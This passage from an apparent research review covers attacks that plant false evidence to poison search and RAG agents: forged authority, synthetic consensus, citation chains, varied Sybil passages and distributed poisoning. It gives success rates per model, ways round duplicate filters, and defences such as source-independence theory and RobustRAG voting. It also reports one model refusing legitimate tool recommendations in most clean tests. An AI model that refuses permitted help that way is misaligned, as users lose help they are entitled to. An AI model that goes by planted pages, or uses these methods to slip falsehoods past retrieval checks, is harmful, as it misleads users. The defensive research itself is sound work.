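| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
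|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
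| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Hidden commands almost never worked, probably because developers train models to ignore instructions inside web pages. False evidence contains no such instructions. On Gemini 3 Flash, text hidden in the same places succeeded in 2.3 percent of cases when it was a command and 18.2 percent when it was a factual claim.

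The citation chain did at least as well as synthetic consensus on all ten models outside the Gemini family. The citations added no evidence, since the review and the forum post were both derived from the first page. But the chain also included a forged authority, so its advantage may not come from the citations alone. Chen and colleagues suggest most models need an apparent authority as well as agreement before they recommend an unfamiliar product.

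The researchers then tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of planted pages. Synthetic consensus succeeded in 39 percent of cases with one page, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. The citation chain showed the same pattern. Repeating one institutional page up to three times made little difference. Moving the three consensus pages from the top to the bottom of the results also had almost no effect.

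The added sources differed in both wording and type, so this test can't show which difference mattered. It also covered only the most vulnerable model. Still, the result for repeated pages matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to copies from one outlet, which persuaded it no more often than a single report did.

The simulation favored the attacker by guaranteeing that the planted pages appeared in the first search. The invented products also had no genuine reviews to contradict the fake ones. In an attack on the bridge's opening year, the planted pages would have to outweigh the county register if the search returned it.

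### Damage that the success rate misses

Some failed attacks still influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's goal. In 15.0 percent of failed citation-chain attacks, the score was at least 0.3 higher than the same model's score without an attack.

Models were also poor judges of the answers they gave under attack. On the consumer-technology requests, each model rated the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers without knowing about the attack. When an attack succeeded, the models rated their own answers 0.609 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them 0.297, a gap of 0.312. The gap was only 0.049 when the attack failed, so GPT-5.4-mini being stricter in general can't explain most of it. Having a model review its own answer as a final step would probably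 miss much of the damage.

The team also tried a defence prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a software security organization. In it, they told the model to examine its sources, look for signs of injected instructions, and require two or three independent sources for a claim. The table shows attack success first without the prompt, then with it.

| Model | All attacks | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
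|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4%, 24.6% | 72.7%, 54.5% | 65.9%, 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1%, 12.9% | 34.1%, 13.6% | 61.4%, 45.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4%, 6.1% | 29.5%, 6.8% | 45.5%, 25.0% |

The prompt helped, but less reliably against the citation chain. Requiring independent sources works only if the model can tell whether sources are independent, and an attacker can appear to meet the requirement by planting three different pages. Changing the software around the agent could make attacks more successful. Under the standard set-up of OpenClaw, an AI assistant, the success rate of forged authority rose from 27.3 to 59.1 percent on Gemini 3 Flash, but fell on the other two models.

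### How robust models resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per case on average, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relied more on what it already knew. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched the most, averaging 4.90 times per case, but 9.1 percent of attacks on it still succeeded, so more searching was not enough to make a model robust.

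A smaller experiment with skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, suggests that relying on memory works poorly for new products. In ten scenarios, three planted sources recommended a fabricated OpenClaw skill. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and gave the command to install it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

But Claude also rejected legitimate options. With no planted pages, it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable OpenClaw skill was legitimate in eight of the ten scenarios. It didn't give a useful answer in any of the ten, while GPT-5.4-mini did in all of them. Claude's perfect score against the fake OpenClaw skills therefore doesn't show that it could tell them from real ones.

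The false rejections may be specific to OpenClaw. Claude made none in three clean tests with another agent system or in eight with ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four OpenClaw scenarios so that the agent would only read information and not act on it, Claude stopped denying OpenClaw's legitimacy but still gave no useful answer in three of them. These samples are too small to give reliable rates, but they show why tests of a defence have to include legitimate recommendations.

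### Tests of newer models

Bi and colleagues tested some models released since SearchGEO on 120 shopping queries. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, adds 770 planted pages to 72,039 real ones and presents the same false claim in three ways. The planted pages either state it directly, place it in natural-looking material such as a buying guide, or support it with invented ratings, certificates, test reports and user feedback. The number of planted pages stays the same, so the test measures how convincing the support looks rather than how many sources there are.

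The table shows how often an agent recommended the fake brand after encountering it, first with a normal prompt and then with a defence prompt.

| Model | Direct claim | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7%, 17.2% | 51.6%, 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3%, 33.3% | 46.8%, 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5%, 10.9% | 35.9%, 18.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7%, 34.4% | 60.9%, 39.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6%, 25.0% | 31.7%, 23.4% |

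These rates can't be compared directly with SearchGEO's, partly because they exclude runs in which the agent never saw the fake brand. But they show that newer models remained vulnerable, and that other Claude models don't necessarily match Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of zero. Even newer models have since been released.

Apparent corroboration made the planted evidence harder to recognize on average, though it didn't fool every model more often. With the normal prompt, the ten models' average score for identifying unreliable evidence fell from 1.02 out of 2 for direct claims to 0.33 for apparent corroboration.

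The defence prompt raised the share of runs in which agents found independent evidence about the brand from about 2 to 17 percent. That share was the same for direct claims and apparent corroboration, so less checking doesn't explain why agents with the prompt recommended the fake brand more often with corroboration (38.6 percent of runs) than with direct claims (28.6 percent). The prompt also made answers from all ten models slightly less useful and increased the amount of text the models processed by an average of 24.5 percent.

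### Six varied passages against six copies

In a Sybil attack, one person operates under several identities. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, compared two document-based versions of this attack. One used six nearly identical passages supporting a false answer, and the other used six differently worded passages supporting the same answer.

They measured the overlap between two passages A and B as

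J(A, B) = (distinct words in both) / (distinct words in either)

The word-overlap score is 1 when the passages use the same words and 0 when they share none. The copies averaged about 1.00 and the varied passages 0.27. Lee and Kim gave the reader model the six planted passages, two that supported the correct answer, and two others. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B on 500 questions.

| Outcome | Six near-copies | Six varied passages |
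|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Hijacked (the attacker's answer) | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Abstained | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Drifted (another wrong answer) | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The model gave the attacker's answer more than five times as often when the planted documents varied in wording as when they were near-copies. Surprisingly, it also gave slightly more correct answers, because the near-copies led it to abstain or give other wrong answers more often. It's unclear why six copies of one claim would produce so many other wrong answers. Some copies may have supported a different answer from the one on record. The researchers had to correct that problem in about a third of an earlier set of document groups with varied wording.

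Metales and colleagues found that copies easily persuaded small models, which also seems to conflict with this result. But in their test, each copy carried a different outlet's name and no document contradicted the claim. Here, the reader also had passages supporting the correct answer.

### Filters for duplicates

A filter that flagged word overlap of 0.60 or more caught every group of near-copies but none of the varied groups. Lee and Kim also tried comparing embeddings, the vectors that represent a passage's meaning.

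| Similarity threshold | Near-copy groups caught | Varied groups caught | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle row may be a worse compromise than it looks, because its detection and false-alarm rates measure different things. The detection rate is for groups of six passages, which contain 15 pairs, while the false-alarm rate is for single pairs of honest passages on the same topic. Ten retrieved documents contain 45 pairs. If each honest pair had an independent 1.8 percent chance of triggering the filter, about 56 percent of sets of ten honest documents would contain at least one flagged pair. The real share would probably be lower, since false alarms tend to involve the same few documents. The attacker in this test also varied only the words, and an adaptive attacker could try to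 make the embeddings less similar.

Metales and colleagues found a similar weakness in a detector for copied news. It caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had rewritten. It also linked 18.9 percent of 200,000 real news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. Discarding all similar documents would therefore remove much honest reporting. Counting them as one source is safer, but that requires detecting their common origin, which may leave no trace in the text.

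### The other wrong outcomes

An attack success rate counts only hijacked answers. Lee and Kim tested five reader models on 2,982 questions with the same mix of ten passages.

| Reader | Correct, no attack | Correct | Hijacked | Abstained | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7% | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.4% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 48.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |
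| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9% | 13.9% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6% | 12.3% | 16.1% | 48.3% | 23.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same hijack rate, but Qwen abstained much more often, while GPT-OSS more often gave other wrong answers (drift). Users can recognize an abstention, but a wrong answer may look like a correct one. Part of the difference came from the scoring, which counted answers over the length limit as drift. GPT-OSS exceeded that limit on 14 to 23 percent of questions.

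The attack did not cause all of the drift. Qwen2.5-72B drifted on 31.7 percent of questions without an attack and 23.8 percent with one. Some correct answers also counted as drift because the scoring required an exact match. The loss of correct answers is a clearer measure of the attack's effect, and for most reader models it was much larger than the hijack rate. The share of questions Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly fell by 27.8 percentage points.

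Six planted passages among ten is a severe test, and a defence that chose the answer most documents supported would also face a planted majority. When Lee and Kim instead added the passages to the retrieval process, about four reached the top ten, and the hijack rate was between 14.6 and 21.7 percent. Better-written passages might be more effective, since in a manual audit of 100 groups, only 76 clearly supported the false answer.

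### Documents that each make part of the case

Each of the varied passages in Lee and Kim's attack supports the false answer. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) instead spreads the case for the false answer across five documents, so that most of them look harmless alone. One might emphasize details that make the false answer seem plausible, another might blur the difference between it and the correct answer, and a third might mention it as background. Only one of the five makes the false claim fairly openly. By default, about four fifths of each document is ordinary text on the subject.

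For the Ostrel Bridge, one planted page could discuss the county's postwar building programme and another could mention anniversary celebrations in 2001. Neither gives an opening year, but both make 1951 easier to believe when a third page gives that date. A check that grades each page separately would miss this combined effect.

Pereira and colleagues tested 108 system configurations, combining two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements and two reader models. They used a regression to estimate the average effect of each choice on attack success.

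| Change to the system | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| Planting documents in both databases instead of one | +11.0 points |
| Using GPT-OSS-120B instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 points |
| Retrieving five documents instead of two | +7.6 points |
| Using graph-based retrieval instead of keyword search | −6.4 points |
| Adding a second, clean database | −8.4 points |

Retrieving more documents brought more of the planted ones together and reduced abstention by 5.6 points, even though it would normally give the reader a better chance of seeing a genuine source. These results are averages, and some combinations behaved differently. For example, retrieval by meaning usually helped, but lost some of its advantage on one dataset when the system retrieved five documents.

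The researchers also built a score for how visibly malicious a document is. Most of the distributed attack's text was rated normal, unlike the text of an earlier, direct attack. This is partly because the score gives the most points for stating the false claim openly, which the distributed attack avoids. The result doesn't show that a detector trained on such documents would miss them.

Adding a clean second database helped because more genuine passages competed with the planted ones for places in the results. It gave the system no new independent sources of evidence, since both databases contained the same genuine dataset. Similarly, a second copy of the county register could make the reader more likely to see the bridge's true opening year, but it would not independently confirm that year.

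## Why text alone cannot prove that sources are independent

To count evidence roots, a system has to know where each document's content came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a working rule for a language model that grades search agents. The model has to trace each cited source to its root and ignore how many websites or organizations appear. Two teams that gathered first-hand information about the same event count as two roots, and a page that says "multiple outlets report" something counts only as whatever those outlets relied on.

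The rule is sensible, but the grader can use only the documents, and their writers may have left out where the content came from. Bara (2026) proved in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method of reading the documents can fully make up for the missing information.

### Two reports that read the same

Suppose again that the Ostrel Bridge is equally likely to have opened in 1934 or 1951, and that two pages give 1951. Each page is right with probability p. If the second author copied the first, the second page adds nothing, and the probability of 1951 is p. If the two authors did their research separately, it is

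p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.7, these probabilities are 0.70 and 0.845. A system given only the two pages and the value of p receives the same input in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them.

The proof also gives a minimum error. Whatever probability the system chooses, it will be off by at least half the distance between the two correct values in one of the cases. That is

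δ(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²])

or about 0.072 for p = 0.7. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the same limit then applies to the average error. Bara states the theorem for two reports, but the same calculation works for more.

| Reports giving 1951 | Correct belief if all copy one report | Correct belief if all are independent | Minimum error in the worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
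| 2 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.927 | 0.114 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.994 | 0.147 |

An attack makes the problem worse, because the theorem assumes that the system knows how reliable each report is and that the copied report was at least an honest attempt. Planted pages aren't evidence for either year, so six of them should leave the probability at 0.5. The same six texts would justify 0.70 if they were copies of one honest report, or 0.994 if they were independent honest reports.

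A system could estimate how common copying is and choose an intermediate belief. If half of all pairs of pages were copies and half were independent, a belief of about 0.75 would be right on average when both pages gave 1951. But the attacker chooses which questions to target, and the average does not apply to those questions.

### Epistemic Sybils

Bara's term for a report that adds nothing is an epistemic Sybil. Let Θ be the fact in question, R the reports the system already has, and Z a new report. Z is an epistemic Sybil if

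I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount that Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R. The definition doesn't depend on wording, authorship or intent. An honest translation can be an epistemic Sybil, and so can a summary by someone who has never heard of the original author.

If every report in a collection Y derives only from the evidence E, then a standard result in information theory gives I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E), which means the reports together carry no more information about Θ than E does. An attacker can therefore create any number of pages from one invented record without adding any information about the bridge. But a system that has only the text can't both ignore every epistemic Sybil and give independent reports their full weight.

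The term "Sybil attack" comes from computer networks that keep copies of data on several machines in case one fails or is hostile. The copies offer no protection if one machine can pose as many. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, this is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A network could make each newcomer solve a computing puzzle, but an attacker with ten times the minimum computing power could pass as ten machines. If the network didn't test all the newcomers at once, the attacker could reuse that power to pass as any number of machines.

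Letting existing members vouch for newcomers also fails. Douceur proved that if a network admits anyone whom a set number of members vouch for, that many attackers can admit unlimited false identities. The citation chains in SearchGEO exploited a similar weakness, since the planted pages cited each other.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that trusted certification was the most commonly cited remedy, although it depends on an authority that gives each participant exactly one identity. Even a perfect authority would solve only part of the problem for evidence, because two journalists with verified names can still rewrite the same press release.

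### Reports that share a root

Counting all reports from one root as a single observation would also be wrong. Suppose the entry for the bridge in the county register is smudged, and six people read it separately. Their combined reading will probably be closer to what the clerk wrote than one person's would be, but none of them can correct a mistake the clerk made.

Bara models this with two kinds of error. The root E differs from the truth by a random error with variance σ², and each report differs from the root by its own reading error with variance ν². The precision of m reports, meaning one divided by the variance of the best estimate from them, is

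J_m = 1 / (σ² + ν²/m)

As m grows, the reading errors average out and the precision approaches a ceiling of 1/σ². If each report has its own root, the precision is m/(σ² + ν²), which grows without limit as m increases.

The same result gives an effective number of reports:

m_eff = m / (1 + r(m − 1))

Here r = σ²/(σ² + ν²) is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. With r = 0, six reports count as six, and with r = 1 they count as one. With r = 0.5 they are worth

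6 / (1 + 0.5 × 5) = 6 / 3.5 ≈ 1.7

independent reports. A hundred reports would be worth 1.98, and no number of them could reach 2. The formula is exact only when errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of reports has the same correlation, so for documents it is at best a rough guide.

The limit on precision is even lower if the readers make the same mistakes, as copies of one language model may. If γ is the correlation between their reading errors, the precision can't exceed 1/(σ² + γν²).

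### Juries with the same evidence

Philosophers studied the same problem long before AI agents existed. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if each juror is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argued that real jurors' errors are not independent, because they all hear the same evidence. For example, if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, that hair can mislead the whole jury.

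Dietrich and List proved that as a jury whose members all see the same evidence grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and the evidence points the wrong way in 10 percent of cases. Then even a unanimous guilty verdict can't raise the probability of guilt above 90 percent. If the law required 95 percent, a unanimous jury of ten million, their example, would not be enough to convict.

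AI agents that all read the same retrieved documents are in much the same position as jurors who share evidence. Adding agents may correct misreadings of the documents, but it can't correct a planted page. Dietrich and List assumed, however, that whoever assesses the verdict knows that the jurors shared their evidence, while Bara's theorem concerns a system that doesn't know this.

### Bara's experiments

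Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small Haiku-class model from Anthropic. The model read short memos about a fictional company's quarterly revenue. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly and the other two indirectly, as a percentage and as growth since the previous quarter, so the model had to work out the total. Each memo's figures also differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount.

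A statistical rule combined the model's reports into an estimate and a range that should contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time. When the rule treated reports from one memo as independent, the range became much too narrow. With one report, the range contained the true value in 94.0 percent of 300 cases. With 32 reports from the same memo, that share fell to 26.3 percent. A rule that accounted for the reports' shared source kept the share between 85.0 and 94.0 percent.

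Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, the range from the rule that assumed independence contained the true value in 40.0 percent of cases. With 16 separate memos, it did so in 92.7 percent, the same as for the rule that used the origins. The number of reports therefore didn't cause the problem by itself.

The model's repeated readings also shared most of their errors, with an estimated γ of 0.719. Bara's estimates imply a total correlation of about 0.81, so by the formula for the effective number, 32 reports from one memo were worth about 1.2 independent ones. When the rule included the extra correlation from these shared errors, its ranges contained the true value 94.0 to 95.3 percent of the time. Bara tested this correction after the simpler rule had failed, but estimated it on separate data.

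In another experiment, Bara tested whether grouping reports by similarity of meaning could identify which ones came from the same memo. Each of 200 cases had four reports, drawn from either one memo or four. The text explaining each estimate used either similar or dissimilar wording. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while changing the number of memos from one to four changed it by only 0.040, which could easily be due to chance. At every similarity threshold, the method either grouped together at least 84.6 percent of the pairs with different origins or separated at least 84.6 percent of the pairs with the same origin.

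This result is less surprising than it looks, because the experiment left almost no trace of origin to find. To control the wording, Bara replaced the model's explanations with prepared text that didn't depend on what the reports had said. The experiment shows how badly grouping by similarity can fail when an attacker controls the wording, but not how often it fails on ordinary documents. The other experiments are also limited, since they used one small model and one kind of invented memo.

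### When repetition from one source helps

Independent sources do not always support a claim more strongly than repeated reports from one source. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, considered an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or gives random readings. In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5 and each instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable. Two positive readings from one instrument raise the probability to 0.80, while one positive reading from each of two instruments raises it only to 0.77.

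In this example, an unreliable instrument gives a positive reading only 20 percent of the time, so two positive readings in a row are evidence that the instrument works.

An attacker's pages are not random in this way. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* replaces the random instrument with one that is biased in a fixed direction when it is unreliable. In their model, reports from two sources with separate chances of being unreliable always confirm a hypothesis more strongly than two reports from a single source. With the numbers from Bovens and Hartmann's example, the first report from a biased source raises the hypothesis's probability to about 0.65, and further reports from that source add nothing. Reports from two separate sources raise it to 0.77.

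Claveau and Grenier did find exceptions for another kind of variety, where testing two different consequences of a hypothesis sometimes confirms it less than testing the same one twice, even if the sources are probably reliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both models treat an unreliable source's output as completely irrelevant to the truth. A planted page may be accurate about everything except the opening year, so neither model fits it exactly.

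### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Although text can't prove that sources are independent, it can contain strong evidence of copying. People who combine databases from many websites have long had to deal with copying, because it spreads false information between sites. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions as examples the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false story about a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

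In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed a method that looks for shared mistakes as a sign of copying. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often agree on the right answer without copying, but they will rarely make the same mistake by chance. The method starts with a guess about which sources copy, estimates which answers are true, and uses those estimates to improve the guess, repeating until the results settle.

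Their formula determines how strong this clue is. With the settings they used to test it on online bookstores, each observation multiplies the odds that one source copied from the other as follows.

| What two sources have in common | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| The same correct answer | × 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | × 400 |
| Different answers | × 0.2 |

The bookstore data contained 24,364 listings of 1,263 books by 877 stores, which often disagreed about a book's authors. The team checked 100 of the books against their covers. Choosing the most common author list was right for 71 percent of them. Weighting stores by their estimated accuracy raised this to 79 percent, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83 percent, and doing both raised it to 87 percent. Also treating similar author lists as partial agreement raised it to 89 percent.

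Dong and colleagues also simulated an attack on a set of 25 sources, of which only five were independent. The attack used one false source and a growing number of copiers to replace a true value. If the copiers repeated all of the false source's values, even 1,000 of them failed. If they copied only half of its other values and filled in the rest at random, six false sources were enough. Four were enough when the original false source was right about everything except the target and the others copied 80 percent of its other values. Changing five values this way took more than 700 false sources.

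The method therefore works well against careless copying, but it can fail against attackers who make their sources look independent. It also needs sources that answer many of the same questions. Two bookstores may list hundreds of the same books, but two short pages about the Ostrel Bridge might have only the opening year in common. If that year is the fact in dispute, the system can't use it as a known mistake.

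### Clues in ordinary articles

A journalist who reports an event independently will usually mention some people, places or organizations that an earlier article didn't. Metales and colleagues measured the share of names in a later article that were missing from a similar earlier one. This measure separated articles reworded by language models from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Comparing the articles' word frequencies worked about as well. The measure of new names was much weaker on ordinary journalism, where it recognized only 17 percent of the articles that derived from the same source.

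The researchers then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and grouped the reports using both this test and their detector for near-copies. A language model judged each claim after receiving only one report from each group. The table shows the share of false claims that the model accepted.

| Judge | Without grouping | Grouped: copies | Grouped: rewrites | Grouped: rewrites with invented details |
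|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 57–67% | 9% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56–62% | 7% | 9% | 25% |

The clues were clearly useful, but they couldn't guarantee that sources were independent. Grouping also reduced the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points with one judge and 10 with the other. The last column shows the results when the attacker adapts. Inventing a few names takes little effort and makes a rewritten page look more like independent reporting. Metales and colleagues consider collusion between outlets that don't copy each other an unsolved problem.

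### When the pages reveal their origin

Some pages cite their sources, so a careful reader can trace a claim to its origin. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether language models do this. It contains 100 sets of five pages about invented subjects, and all the pages in a set ultimately rely on the same weak source. In one set, several pages say that a town was founded in 1204, but the claim goes back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. For 96 of the sets, the benchmark also includes a matching version with at least two independent primary records.

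Seven of the twelve models presented the weakly supported claim as established in 29 to 96 percent of cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, did so in at most 5 percent and still accepted 79 to 100 percent of the well-supported claims.

Most of the models were not really following the citations, however. When Jiao and colleagues gave every page the same neutral style and changed only the links between them, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded very differently to one shared origin than to two separate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that resisted every attack in SearchGEO, presented most of the single-origin claims as established, although it had almost never done so when the origin's own text sounded weak. It may have resisted the SearchGEO attacks because the planted pages seemed suspicious rather than because it could trace where their claims came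 from.

Models can also identify a shared origin and then fail to act on it. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Adding GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3. The model most prone to accepting weak claims still presented 22 of 30 as established when given a map of the citations, but none when given a plain statement of the verdict.

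Checking citations can reveal that pages share a source only if the citations are honest. An attacker who plants three pages has no reason to link them all to the same forum post, and can cite a different invented archive on each.

### The limits of provenance

Because text alone isn't enough, a system needs other information about where documents came from. Provenance records can provide it, but Bara describes several ways they can fall short. Two documents with different recorded roots may share an earlier source that nobody recorded. For example, two local histories might cite different archives that both took the bridge's opening year from the same mistaken newspaper report. An attacker can also forge the roots, and even a genuine record of where a document came from doesn't make its contents true.

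Rewarding independent sources may encourage people to hide copying. If a system gives more weight to separate sources, a publisher gains by removing the credit to the news agency that supplied the story. Bara leaves open how to design a system in which nobody benefits from lying about where material came from.

When a system can't establish how its sources are related, Bara recommends combining them cautiously. In the bridge example, the most cautious choice would be to count all agreeing pages as one. Six copies would then leave the probability at 0.70, but so would six independent pages, which would otherwise raise it to 0.994. A system that required 95 percent confidence would never answer from such sources, however many honest ones it found.

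## Defences that compare, isolate and outvote retrieved documents

Text alone isn't enough to determine how many evidence roots a set of documents has, but a system can still limit how much a few planted pages change its answer. Many defences try to do this using only the retrieved documents. Some generate an answer from each document separately and take a vote. Others remove documents that look too different from the rest or too similar to each other. Nearly all of these defences work only if planted documents are a minority.

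### Answering from each document separately

An ordinary RAG system gives the language model all the retrieved documents in one prompt, so a single planted page can affect how the model uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question separately for each document or small group of documents. If the text contains no answer, the model outputs "I don't know". The system then combines the answers.

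For multiple-choice questions it simply takes the answer with the most votes. Let k be the number of retrieved documents and k′ the number of planted ones among them. The planted documents push k′ genuine ones off the list, which leaves k − k′. If v₁ and v₂ are the votes that these remaining documents give to the most popular answer and the runner-up, the attacker can't change the result as long as

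v₁ − v₂ > k′

because k′ documents can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. The planted documents may contain any text and take any rank.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "1934" and "It opened in 1934" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts a keyword only once per answer, so a page gains nothing by repeating itself. It keeps every keyword whose count is at least

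μ = min(α · n, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. The reader then writes the final answer from the question and the surviving keywords, without the documents.

For some questions, RobustRAG can certify that no single planted document could make its answer wrong. To test this, the researchers worked out every list of surviving keywords that an attacker with one planted document could produce for each question, generated an answer from each list and recorded the worst. With ten documents and the model Mistral 7B, RobustRAG answered 71 percent of the news questions in the RealtimeQA benchmark correctly without an attack, and 38 percent were certified. The certified share on Natural Questions was 26 percent.

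The attacks tested did much less damage than this worst case allows. When Xiang and colleagues planted one PoisonedRAG document among the ten, RobustRAG still answered 72 percent of the RealtimeQA questions correctly. The attack succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent against ordinary RAG. The certified figure is lower because it covers every document an attacker could plant.

However, a running system can't use the certificate to decide whether to trust a particular answer, because computing it requires the genuine documents and the correct answer. The certificate measures performance on a benchmark, so users can't learn from it whether their own question is among the 38 percent.

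RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG in these tests. It also suits only questions that one document can answer. Finding where a bridge's designer was born, for example, may require one page that names the designer and another that gives the designer's birthplace. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into single steps and defending each step separately.

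### Two planted pages, then six

Suppose a system retrieves ten pages about the Ostrel Bridge. Every planted page gives the opening year as 1951, and every genuine page that mentions the year gives 1934. The table shows the vote for different numbers of planted pages, first if all the genuine pages mention the year and then if only half do.

| Planted pages | Genuine pages | All genuine pages give the year | Half of them do |
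|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1934 wins, 8 to 2 | 1934 wins, 4 to 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 1934 wins, 6 to 4 | 1951 wins, 4 to 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 1951 wins, 6 to 4 | 1951 wins, 6 to 2 |

With two planted pages the vote protects the user, and with six it gives the attacker's answer. The rule doesn't always turn over at half, though, because pages without a date don't vote. If a share a of the genuine pages give the year, the correct answer wins only while the number of planted pages is below

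k · a / (1 + a)

For ten pages this is 5 when every genuine page gives the year, about 3.3 when half do, and 2 when a quarter do.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) counted how many of the documents that Google Search returned for three benchmarks contained the correct answer word for word. The averages were 19, 26 and 31 percent, so a quarter is a realistic share. At those shares, two or three planted pages out of ten would win the vote. The true shares may be somewhat higher, since some documents probably gave the answer in other words.

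RobustRAG's keyword rule can let the false year through even earlier. If two planted pages and eight genuine ones all give a year, n is 10 and the threshold μ is 2. The keyword "1951" has a count of exactly 2, so it is kept alongside "1934". The reader then has to choose between the two years without seeing the documents or the counts. It may still choose correctly, but the vote no longer decides the answer. If only five pages give any year, the threshold falls to 1 and a single planted page can put "1951" on the list.

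A majority rule also blocks true corrections. If the county really had discovered last week that the bridge opened in 1951, nine outdated pages would outvote the one accurate page.

Several defences retrieve more documents than the reader needs, so that planted ones are less likely to be a majority. Five planted pages fill a list of five but only half of a list of ten. This helps if more genuine pages on the subject exist. If the question is about an obscure bridge, the extra pages may be about other bridges and add no votes.

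### The largest set without a contradiction

ReliabilityRAG, by Shen and colleagues, compares whole answers instead of reducing them to keywords. As in RobustRAG, the reader first answers from each document separately, and the system drops documents that yield no answer. It then links any two documents if an entailment model gives at least a 0.5 probability that their answers contradict each other. Next, it looks for the largest set of documents with no links between them, called a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. The reader then answers from the full text of the chosen documents.

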